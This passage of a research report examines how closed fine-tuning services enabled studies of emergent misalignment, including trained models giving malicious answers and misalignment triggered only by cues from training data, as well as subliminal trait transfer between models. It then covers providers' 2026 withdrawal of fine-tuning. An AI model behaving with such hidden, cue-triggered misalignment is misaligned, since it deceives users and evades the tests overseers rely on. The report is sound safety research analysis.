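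GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions, but Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues picked these questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent, which is a fairer figure and still high for a model fine-tuned only on programming.

Control datasets helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to produce the effect. Betley and colleagues also found no emergent misalignment when users in the training data said they wanted insecure code for educational purposes. This suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered, since an assistant that gives flawed code to an unsuspecting user seems malicious in a way that one helping a teacher who asked for it does not.

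Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later revised that conclusion in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational data and found significant misalignment when the test questions included cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational. The explanation in the training data had limited the misalignment to certain prompts but had not prevented it.

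The effect was harder to find in open-weight models. Only two of the 12 that Schreiber and Goldstein tested showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (weights). But the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a larger effect than the closed GPT-4o. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between training on insecure and secure code was 3.74 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2.38 for GPT-4o. Across all 13 models, larger ones tended to have larger gaps (a correlation of 0.67). That correlation depends heavily on a few very large models, and the researchers had to use an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size.

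Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, made a more direct comparison between large models. They trained two OpenAI models and two open-weight Qwen models on the code from the original study, then asked each the original eight questions 30 times. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers:

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
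|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The gap between the two kinds of training was 28 points for GPT-4o and 21 and 30 points for the Qwen models, so on these questions the large open-weight models were about as vulnerable as GPT-4o. The gap was 52 points for GPT-4.1, so the size of the effect in one model may not predict its size in another, even when the same company made both. Training on secure code also lowered the Qwen models' scores, but not those of the OpenAI models. This difference could come from the models or from the training methods, because Costa and Vicente trained Qwen through a different service and could not use an identical procedure.

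Other training data can produce the effect in much smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which open-weight models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. The weak results in small models were therefore partly due to the insecure-code dataset.

### What OpenAI could see inside GPT-4o

Betley and colleagues could show that GPT-4o had changed, but OpenAI's service gave them no way to examine what had changed inside it or when during training the change had happened. Schreiber and Goldstein used saved copies of their open-weight models to find that a model had learned, on average, 93 percent of the coding task before it became misaligned, so stopping early would have avoided most of the harm.

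Because the researchers had no such copies of GPT-4o, they trained it again at 3 percent of the default learning rate. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the performance on the task. The result is useful to customers, but the researchers tried only one reduced rate and still could not tell when the misalignment began.

Wang and colleagues had access that outside researchers lacked. They repeated the basic finding and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, with separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect. An outside team could have attempted these experiments as a customer, if its files passed the data screening.

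Wang and colleagues next trained a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI does not sell and which had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so safety training had neither caused the effect nor protected the model from it. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from o3-mini, a reasoning model, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one. OpenAI's researchers could also read o3-mini's intermediate reasoning, where models rewarded for insecure code or bad advice sometimes referred to taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

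The team looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers try to work out what it represents from the texts that activate it most strongly. The team trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text, which people outside OpenAI do not have.

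The team then ran the same test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation had risen. They tested the top 1,000 by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes its answer:

h′ = h + λd

Here h is the model's activation at one token, d is the feature's direction, and λ is the strength of the change. If a feature helps cause misalignment, a positive λ should make the original model misaligned and a negative λ should make a misaligned model behave better. This tests causation, while the ranking alone could show only that the feature and the misalignment rose together.

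Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were related to sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers and suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned versions. The rise in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the experiment from every aligned one.

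These results support a plausible explanation for why training a model on bad advice also changes its answers on other subjects. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. Villains give bad advice, so when a customer trains the model on bad advice, becoming more like a villain is an easy way to lower the loss. A villain's other habits then appear when someone asks about something else.

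The features could also serve as an early warning. When 5 percent of the training data was wrong, the toxic-persona feature was already noticeably more active, although the team's ordinary test still detected no misaligned answers. Those appeared only at 25 percent wrong data for health advice and 75 percent for code. An outsider who could only question the model would have missed the earlier rise in the feature's activity.

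The evidence is strong for GPT-4o, but it comes from the company that makes the model, and nobody else can repeat the analysis. The team acknowledges that this was a fairly easy case because they already knew which behaviour to look for. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) has since added some support from outside the company, reporting similar changes across the models it examined. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role play became more active, while features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant became less active.

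Costa and Vicente studied behaviour in closed models and internals in an open one. They asked each model to play 100 different characters and answer a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19 percent of its answers. This rose to 48 percent after training on secure code and to 73 percent after training on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente propose that the training damages a model's general ability to represent different characters, as well as making its usual character worse.

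They could look for that damage only in Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activations while it prepared to play 1,000 characters, and measured how many directions the variation between characters covered:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the amount of variation along the i-th direction. PR would be 50 if the variation were spread equally over 50 directions, and 1 if it all lay along one. PR was lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, most clearly in the model's last layers. This agrees with the proposed explanation, although it comes from only one training run of each kind. Researchers can only infer from GPT-4o's answers whether the same thing happened inside it.

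### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Initially, it seemed that a company that discovered emergent misalignment in its model could fix it with a little more training. Wang and colleagues reported that training an affected GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

Dubiński and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to test this and other remedies on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In one experiment they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and trained at least three models on each mixture. They then asked the original eight questions twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text. The instruction had no harmful content, but it resembled the training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

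| Insecure code in the training file | GPT-4o, formatted as Python | GPT-4.1, formatted as Python |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The rate on the plain questions stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and below 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90 percent insecure code, so these models would have looked almost perfectly safe on a standard test.

The researchers found the same pattern with recipes. They trained GPT-4o on a file in which a fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes containing something poisonous and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. It also kept its accuracy on a truthfulness test, so a check of its general quality would not have revealed the problem either.

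Further training on as many as 10,000 harmless examples also did not completely remove the effect. Models that gave good answers to the plain questions could still give misaligned ones when the prompt contained a cue from the insecure code. Wang and colleagues' main test did not include such cues, so their remedy may have hidden some of the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the remedies worthwhile because these often reduced misaligned answers even when the cues were present.

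These experiments needed many training runs on the same named models and a good idea of what to ask, but no access to the weights or internals. Dubiński and colleagues also found the effect of mixing data in DeepSeek-V3.1, so it is unlikely to be specific to OpenAI's service.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Another surprising result of 2025 came partly from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a preference to another model through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and punctuation, and train a second model, the student, on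 the rest. When they ask the student to name its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than it did before the training.

The finding matters because developers often train models on text written by other models. If an unwanted trait can pass between models through plain numbers, developers cannot rely on reading or filtering the text to catch it. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

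Nief and colleagues set out to explain the difference, and worked on open-weight models because OpenAI does not describe its fine-tuning procedure in detail. They trained students on 10,000 lists each, repeated the experiment with six sets of data, and varied the rank of the adapter, which controls how much the training can change the model. Before training, Qwen named the wolf in 8.9 percent of answers. After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, the results were:

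| Adapter rank | Answers naming the wolf |
|---|---|
| 4 | 9.1% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

Cloud and colleagues had used rank 8 for their open-weight models, so they missed the effect for some animals where a higher rank would have revealed it. The effect faded again at the highest ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, removing Qwen's usual prompt during the test reduced the wolf's share from 50.4 to 12.9 percent. Nief and colleagues also found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. They conclude that it is a fragile by-product of training with adapters.

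Researchers could not tell whether Nief and colleagues' explanation applies to the GPT results, because they could not check whether OpenAI's service trains all of a model's weights or only adapters. Costa and Vicente state that it trains all the weights, while Microsoft says that Azure uses adapters for OpenAI's models. If OpenAI also used adapters of a suitable rank, the GPT results would fit the explanation. If it trained all the weights, GPT-4o would be a counterexample, and the explanation might hold only for small models. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing its training method, without giving anyone access to the weights.

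### Testing whether a developer used a dataset

Researchers have also used fine-tuning to investigate what a developer did before releasing a model. If a publisher suspects that a company trained a model on its books, the model's ability to continue a passage from one of them is weak evidence, because a capable model can often guess what comes next. Older statistical tests need token probabilities, which some providers do not give.

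Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models*, proposed a test for whether a model was trained on a given dataset, using only a fine-tuning service and the model's ordinary answers. Training on new material partly overwrites what a model learned earlier. If the model has seen the dataset before, fine-tuning on it should revive the old memory and change the model's answers more sharply than fine-tuning on unfamiliar data would.

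The publisher splits each suspect document in half, using the first half as a prompt and the second as the wanted answer. It trains the model on some of the documents and keeps the others for testing. For each test document i, it compares the model's continuation before the training with its continuation afterwards and calculates a similarity score sᵢ. A low score means that the answer changed a lot. The publisher then does the same with documents that the developer cannot have used, such as unpublished ones, and compares the two sets of scores:

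D = max |F_suspect(s) − F_unseen(s)|

F(s) is the share of scores at or below s, so D is the largest gap between the two sets' shares. A standard statistical test turns D into a p-value, the chance of finding a gap at least this large if the suspect documents' scores followed the same distribution as those of unseen documents. Xiong and colleagues treat a p-value below 0.1 as evidence that the developer used the data.

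They first tried this on open-weight models whose training data is public, so they knew the right answers. With Pythia-410M, a small model, the test identified 15 of the 22 datasets the developers had used and raised no false alarms on unseen data. A positive result was therefore informative, but a negative one was much less so because the test missed about a third of the datasets.

Xiong and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service with the default settings, for about $156 per dataset. The p-value was about 0.00006 for books they believed OpenAI had used and 0.711 for books they believed it had not. The difference is clear and in the expected direction, but one result per group is not enough to estimate an error rate, and OpenAI has not published a list that would confirm this grouping. They also note that earlier methods often looked better than they were because the seen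 texts were older than the unseen ones. A similar age difference between the two groups of books could affect this test too.

The test also relies on the suspected company being honest. Xiong and colleagues assume that the service really trains the model, that the publisher questions the same version before and after training, and that the answers reflect the effect of the training. The provider controls all three. It could limit the training or randomise the answers, and a routine filter update could unintentionally disturb the comparison.

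Xiong and colleagues examined one form of concealment by adding random noise to the output scores of an open-weight model. Moderate noise did not defeat the test. Enough noise to defeat it more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, so customers would notice. But a dishonest provider would have other methods that are harder to notice, such as treating one customer's job differently.

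A positive result would give a publisher reason to demand the company's records, but it would not prove copying. The long verbatim passages that Liu and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o and Gemini are more persuasive, because a skeptic can compare them with the books. Both kinds of evidence require access to the model in dispute, since training Llama cannot show whether OpenAI used a certain novel.

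### Could open-weight models have done the same work?

Published research suggests that most scientists manage without closed fine-tuning services. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined highly cited papers from 2019 to 2024 that named certain models in their titles or abstracts. They counted 258 papers that needed the weights of an open model, about two thirds of which involved fine-tuning. Another 129 papers used GPT-4 or Claude 3, in every case by prompting rather than fine-tuning. A separate search found eight papers that had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through its service.

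Miller and colleagues found that most of the fine-tuning papers in the open-model group could not have used OpenAI's service. Some used training methods it did not offer, and others had more data than its 512-megabyte limit allowed.

The counts don't measure how useful closed access is. Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted open models, so all 258 papers in that group needed weights. Their search for closed fine-tuning was also narrower, and the period ended before the main discoveries of 2025. More importantly, if a service is expensive and restrictive, researchers will rarely use it even when they would learn a lot from it.

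Miller and colleagues add that providers reveal so little about their training procedures that most studies using these services have limited scientific validity. This is a serious objection to studies that try to explain an effect, as the dispute over subliminal learning shows. It is a weaker objection to studies of what happens when a customer trains GPT-4o, because the customer and the researchers both use OpenAI's hidden procedure.

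Open-weight models are better for studying mechanisms. Researchers can save copies during training, change one setting at a time and examine the activations. The findings on early stopping and the role of adapter rank both came from such experiments. Open-weight models have also become more capable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones.

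In early 2025, researchers still had a practical reason to begin with GPT-4o. Most of the open models in Miller and colleagues' study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough for academics to run on one or a few processors. Models that small usually showed little or no effect from the insecure-code data, so a team that used only them could easily have abandoned the idea. GPT-4o's advantage has since shrunk. Costa and Vicente trained Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters through Tinker, a service that trains open-weight models on its own computers.

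### From one model to another

The argument for substitution also depends on whether a test on one model can predict failures in another setting. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied a related question in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Since evaluators can never try every prompt, the paper examines whether tests that modify a model, for example by fine-tuning it, could indicate what untried prompts might bring out.

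Researchers tested 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, that had been modified in an attempt to remove knowledge useful for making biological weapons. They measured how much of that knowledge they could recover with five tests based on prompts and six based on modifying the model. In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning tests recovered at least as much as the best prompt.

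The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt-based test that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it in 60 of the 65 versions. This is a better check because the people who built the defences could not have prepared for it. So if fine-tuning fails to recover an ability, an evaluator has some reason to expect that new prompts will fail too, but the five exceptions show that this isn't guaranteed.

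Nearly all of the 65 versions came from eight methods of removing knowledge, with eight versions saved from each, so they were not independent models. A second experiment tested whether nine versions of Llama would refuse harmful requests, and its results were more ambiguous. Fine-tuning again tended to be the stronger test, but with so few models Che and colleagues found no clear evidence that its results reliably tracked those of the prompts. They also caution that models other than Llama might behave differently.

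Che and colleagues could use Llama to establish that the test works, but the test gives information only about the modified model. Their results therefore make fine-tuning access more valuable to people who test closed models. To learn what a clever user might get from a closed model, an evaluator would have to fine-tune that model, and a small adapter trained on screened data might give a falsely reassuring result.

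One model can be a poor substitute for another in studying emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found no emergent misalignment in OpenAI's open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, after training on insecure code. The smaller model behaved slightly better after that training than after training on secure code. Someone who relied on these models would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o was safe to train on insecure code.

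The safeguards around a closed model are even harder to study using an open model as a substitute. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues describe how closed developers combine safety training with filters on inputs and outputs, and enforce rules on how customers use the model. Researchers can build a copy of these safeguards around Llama, but they would be testing their own filters and their own guesses about the provider's rules.

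Experiments on open-weight models can support a claim such as "training on bad advice can make a language model broadly malicious", especially when the effect appears in several model families. They cannot show how often this happens in GPT-4.1, whether OpenAI's checks would catch it, or whether a later update has fixed it. To answer those questions, researchers have to train GPT-4.1 itself repeatedly, which became much harder for outsiders when OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers in 2026.

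## The withdrawal and rationing of customer fine-tuning, 2026

OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service in May 2026. Two months earlier, Amazon had stopped taking new training jobs for the only Claude model its customers could fine-tune. Google instead opened fine-tuning for newer Gemini models, though apparently not for its strongest ones.

### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI is closing the service in stages, starting with organisations that had never used it. Customers are also losing the models they have already trained, because a tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires the model it was built on. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its schedule of product retirements, lists the October removals described below.

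| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train one |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini stop working |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, and so do all versions tuned from them |

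The May cut-off took effect on the day OpenAI announced it. From then on, only groups that had previously fine-tuned an OpenAI model could do so. This restricted independent replication, which is the most convincing check of a surprising result.

The 60-day rule suits businesses better than research teams. A company whose product runs on a tuned model uses it every day, whereas a research team may query a batch of models for two weeks and then spend months on the analysis. As the rule is worded, a team that read the notice in time could have kept its access by sending one prompt, costing about a cent, to an old tuned model in the weeks before 2 July.

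A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have about a week to query it before the January shutdown. OpenAI announced the shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead, although it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, but it cited neither in its notice. In May, a customer in the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* still expected six months' notice.

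After 14 January, ordinary OpenAI customers will have no models left to tune. Another customer in that thread said that only the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini could still be trained in May. OpenAI withdrew two of those in October and will withdraw the rest in January. It also ruled out adding new models during the wind-down, according to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026).

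### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI did not explain in its public notice why it is ending fine-tuning, but Sawers quotes an email in which the company gave developers its reasons. It wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats", that prompting is now "cheaper and faster", and that fewer uses therefore require fine-tuning.

The passages that Sawers quotes do not mention safety, nor do those that a customer copied into another forum thread, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. OpenAI says that it retires old models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, but that remark is about models in general, not customer training. It cited reliability and a simpler choice for developers as its reasons for removing models in October. This evidence does not support calling the withdrawal a safety measure, whatever its effect on safety turns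 out to be.

In the same month, however, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* recommended fine-tuning to its customers for better results than prompting alone can give, shorter prompts and faster replies. Both companies may be right about different customers. A firm that wants answers in a fixed format may now get them through prompting, while a firm that sends millions of short requests may still save money with a tuned model. OpenAI's reasoning does not apply to research into the effects of training itself.

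### What Microsoft still sells

Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on its own timetable. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), posted on a Microsoft blog in February, told customers that Microsoft would be the only provider of fine-tuning for those two models from April. That fits the forum customer's list, which left out GPT-4o. Anyone repeating a GPT-4o experiment therefore probably had to leave OpenAI's service even before the May announcement.

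Microsoft also moved to close training to new customers, but gave existing customers longer than OpenAI did. Under its published schedule as of June 2026, existing customers could train GPT-4o until at least 1 April 2027 and GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027, and use the tuned models until October 2027, nine months after OpenAI's shutdown. For everyone else, training would end when the underlying model retired, in the first half of October 2026.

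A team with an older Microsoft account can still run new experiments on GPT-4o, with some limitations. Microsoft trains small adapters, while OpenAI has never fully described its method, so a different result might come from the procedure rather than a fault in the original study. The June schedule also set the retirement of the untuned GPT-4o for 1 October 2026, a year before that of its tuned versions. After OpenAI's copy is withdrawn in January, a researcher will be able to train GPT-4o at Microsoft but won't be able to ask the original the same questions. Saved answers from the original would help, as would a control model trained on harmless data, although Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that harmless data can itself weaken refusals.

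Microsoft's service is unusually useful for checking other people's work because a customer can copy saved versions of a tuned model to another subscription. One team could in principle give its model to another team to query, though the second team would have to pay an hourly hosting charge. Microsoft removes a tuned model from service after 15 days without use, but it keeps the model, and the customer can redeploy it.

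Fine-tuning access to newer OpenAI models is by invitation. Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 only to customers it selects. It pauses each job when the cost reaches $5,000, and the customer can then choose to continue. One long job could therefore cost more than the 60-job study described earlier, which cost about $3,000.

### The end of Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon

Amazon opened fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku in 2024. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude models, so Amazon's rules for old models determined how long outsiders could train any Claude model.

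Amazon gives a model "Legacy" status when its developer schedules it for retirement. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, customers can then no longer start fine-tuning jobs on the model or reserve new capacity for it. New customers cannot use it, and existing ones may lose access after 15 days without activity. Those who already have a tuned model can keep using it until the retirement date, but the developer may raise the price after at least three months.

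Claude 3 Haiku became a Legacy model on 10 March 2026 in Oregon, the only region where customers could fine-tune it. Its price there could rise from 10 June, and it stopped working there on 10 September. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, the ordinary version remained available in six other regions for about two more months. It was due to stop working in the last of them, in Canada, on 27 November.

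Under Amazon's own rules, customers could not start new fine-tuning jobs on Claude 3 Haiku after March. Yet Sawers wrote in May that customers could still fine-tune Claude on Bedrock, and as late as July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Claude 3 Haiku as the only Claude model open to tuning. No later Claude model has replaced it in Amazon's published documents, although customers could still train Amazon's own Nova models.

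Under the same rules, Bedrock also ended fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3 when they became Legacy models on 30 September. This was only an inconvenience for researchers, who can still train Llama elsewhere. But they have no copy of Claude 3 Haiku on which to check the behavior that Murphy and colleagues reported.

Amazon's policy for models launched since 7 September 2026 keeps these restrictions. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most models get six months in Legacy status, but some get 45 days. Peer review can easily take longer than that, so a reviewer might request another training run after the model has been retired. But no new jobs can start during the Legacy period, so the practical deadline for an experiment is the day a model becomes Legacy, not the day it retires.

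### Google's newer models

In April 2026, a business running tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro asked on Google's developer forum which model it should move to, in a thread titled *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. It expected Google to shut down Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June, and customers could not yet tune any Gemini 3 model.

By June, Google was offering tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to approved customers only. In *Allowlist request*, Dev_Team1, a customer who had an active billing account and a dataset ready to upload, asked for approval. Only the older 2.5 models appeared in the customer's list of tunable models. A reply advised the customer to contact a sales representative "if you have one", or else to try a different forum. Doctoral students, unlike large companies, usually have no such representative. Being ready to pay was not enough to get access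 in this case, though one exchange cannot show how many requests Google approved.

If the restriction applied to the next model in the series at all, it did not last long. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, and by July Google Cloud's sample instructions used it as the model to train. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives a retirement date of 19 May 2027 or later, which is enough time to plan a study, run it and let another team repeat it.

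On 20 November 2026 Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available. Customers can also train an already tuned model further and use copies saved during training. Safety researchers can use both features, for example, to test remedies for misalignment or to find out when it began.

Google has also added preference tuning, in which the customer supplies answers that the model should favour over others. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* describes a setting called beta, which controls how closely the tuned model stays to the original, and recommends values from 0.01 to 0.5. Lower values allow larger changes, except that at zero the model learns nothing. Developers often use preference data to teach refusals, so this method lets an outsider study something closer to a developer's own safety training than fine-tuning on example answers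 would.

Google did not mention fine-tuning in its announcements about the Gemini 4 models up to late November. It may add fine-tuning later, as it did for the 3 series, but independent researchers could not count on that in December 2026.

### How far the tunable models lag behind

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. The table compares these three models with the newest closed model from each developer that customers could train through a standard service in early December.

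| Developer | Newest model open to tuning | Who could train it | Leading public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | Recently active customers, until 6 January 2027 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | None | Nobody | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Cloud customers generally | Gemini 4 Neon |

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the best OpenAI model that an active customer could train was about 20 months old. With o4-mini gone, OpenAI's ordinary customers also had no reasoning model to train. Google's gap was much smaller, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still belongs to an earlier generation than Gemini 4, and to a line that Google designs for speed and low cost. Customers could no longer train any Anthropic model.

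Research on older models is still worth doing, but newer models may not behave the same way. In Costa and Vicente's comparison, insecure code affected GPT-4.1 almost twice as strongly as GPT-4o, although OpenAI released the two less than a year apart. A weakness found in GPT-4.1 is a reason to test GPT-6.2 Astra for it, but a poor guide to how severe it would be in the newer model.

The gap also limits the search for hidden abilities. If fine-tuning brings out a dangerous skill in GPT-4.1, newer models may well have that skill without extra training, while finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model two generations later is safe. Fine-tuning the strongest model would be the most informative experiment, but ordinary customers could not do it.

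### What happens to one GPT-4o study

The training data from the insecure-code study in which Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment will survive a shutdown. Other teams have already used it on different models, and a sceptic can still check the 6,000 examples for hints of malice that might explain the result. The experiment's code will also remain readable, but the parts that call GPT-4o will no longer work as written.

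People can also read saved answers to judge whether the grading was fair, and a statistician can recalculate the rates. Some of this work will be harder because researchers often use the same models as graders. Costa and Vicente had GPT-4o score every answer in their comparison, and Qi and colleagues used GPT-4, whose last versions were withdrawn in October. A new grader can score old answers, but it may score them higher or lower than the original grader did. To compare an old study with a new one, researchers would first have to grade both sets of answers with the same model.

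Researchers will not be able to ask the fine-tuned GPT-4o new questions. This is a serious loss because later work on this finding relied on new questions and new training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein had to train GPT-4o again to show that a lower learning rate avoided most of the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues needed new training runs, and questions the original team had not asked, to show that an innocent explanation in the training data does not prevent misalignment. If OpenAI had shut the models down in early 2025, researchers might still believe that such an explanation prevents it.

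Uncertainty about training runs also becomes permanent. If a team saved answers from only five runs, better grading or analysis cannot show how a sixth would have turned out. After January, only customers whom Microsoft still serves can do further runs, and they must use Microsoft's training method.

Teams that still have working models can reduce the damage by archiving the models' answers before the shutdown. At the 2024 prices for a tuned GPT-4o, collecting 20 short answers to each of 5,000 varied questions would cost a little under $500. An archive of that size, with the exact prompts and settings, would let later researchers test many ideas that the original team never had. It would be less useful for studying long conversations, because each question in them depends on the model's last reply.

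OpenAI says customers may "in some cases" be able to keep using a retired model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for their own use. It publishes no price or conditions and refers customers to its sales team. It does not say whether dedicated capacity would cover a tuned model, and nothing in the offer suggests that it would reopen training. Amazon similarly allows for a private arrangement between a customer and the model's developer.

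Most academic groups probably could not afford the price. Amazon charged about $87,600 a month for reserved capacity even for Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest Claude 3 model. OpenAI might charge much less or much more. A team that could pay would still preserve the model mainly for its own use, and an outside sceptic would need the team's permission to query the model.

### Less misuse and less evidence

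Closing the fine-tuning service removes a cheap way to defeat the refusals of OpenAI's models. It also stops customers from accidentally weakening those refusals when they train on harmless documents.

How much deliberate misuse the withdrawal prevents depends on the alternatives. Someone who wants a model without refusals can still retrain an open-weight one, and some of these are newer than anything OpenAI's customers could tune. Microsoft's catalogue includes Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, dated April 2026, a year after GPT-4.1. For a criminal with some technical skill, losing GPT-4.1 is an inconvenience. The withdrawal may stop people who could upload a file but couldn't run a large model themselves, although commercial training services make open-weight models easier for them to use too.

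The case for restriction is much stronger for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. If these models can do dangerous things that no open-weight model can, selling fine-tuning that removes their refusals would give misusers something they could not get elsewhere. The companies' decision not to offer tuning for their strongest models may therefore prevent more harm than OpenAI's withdrawal of tuning for its older ones. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because the companies have not published how often customers misused tuned models or how often monitoring caught the misuse.

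Some of the lost evidence will matter less now. If no customer can train GPT-4.1, the effect of customer training on its refusals is no longer an urgent question. But Microsoft's invited customers can still train GPT-5, and the public may use the resulting products without any independent researcher having tested how that training affects the model. The loss also affects research unrelated to customers' products. An author who begins to suspect in 2027 that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on her novel will not be able to use OpenAI's service, as Liu and colleagues did, to look for long passages of it.

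For the older models, the loss to research looks larger than the gain in safety. People seeking to misuse GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 have good substitutes, but a researcher checking a claim about GPT-4o has none. OpenAI could recover much of the loss at little risk by keeping the tuned models behind published studies available to query, with its usual filters and monitoring. This would require no new training, and the possibility of dedicated capacity suggests that the company can keep a retired model running if it chooses.

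## Vetted access for evaluators, 2025 to 2026

In June 2026, a month after OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service, the research organisation METR (2026) reported that OpenAI had given it a version of a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that lacked the usual safeguards. Ordinary customers could not buy that version. External evaluators such as METR usually work under confidentiality agreements and often test a model before its release. As customers lose the ability to train closed models, independent security research depends more on what these evaluators can do and who can become one.

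### The European code of practice

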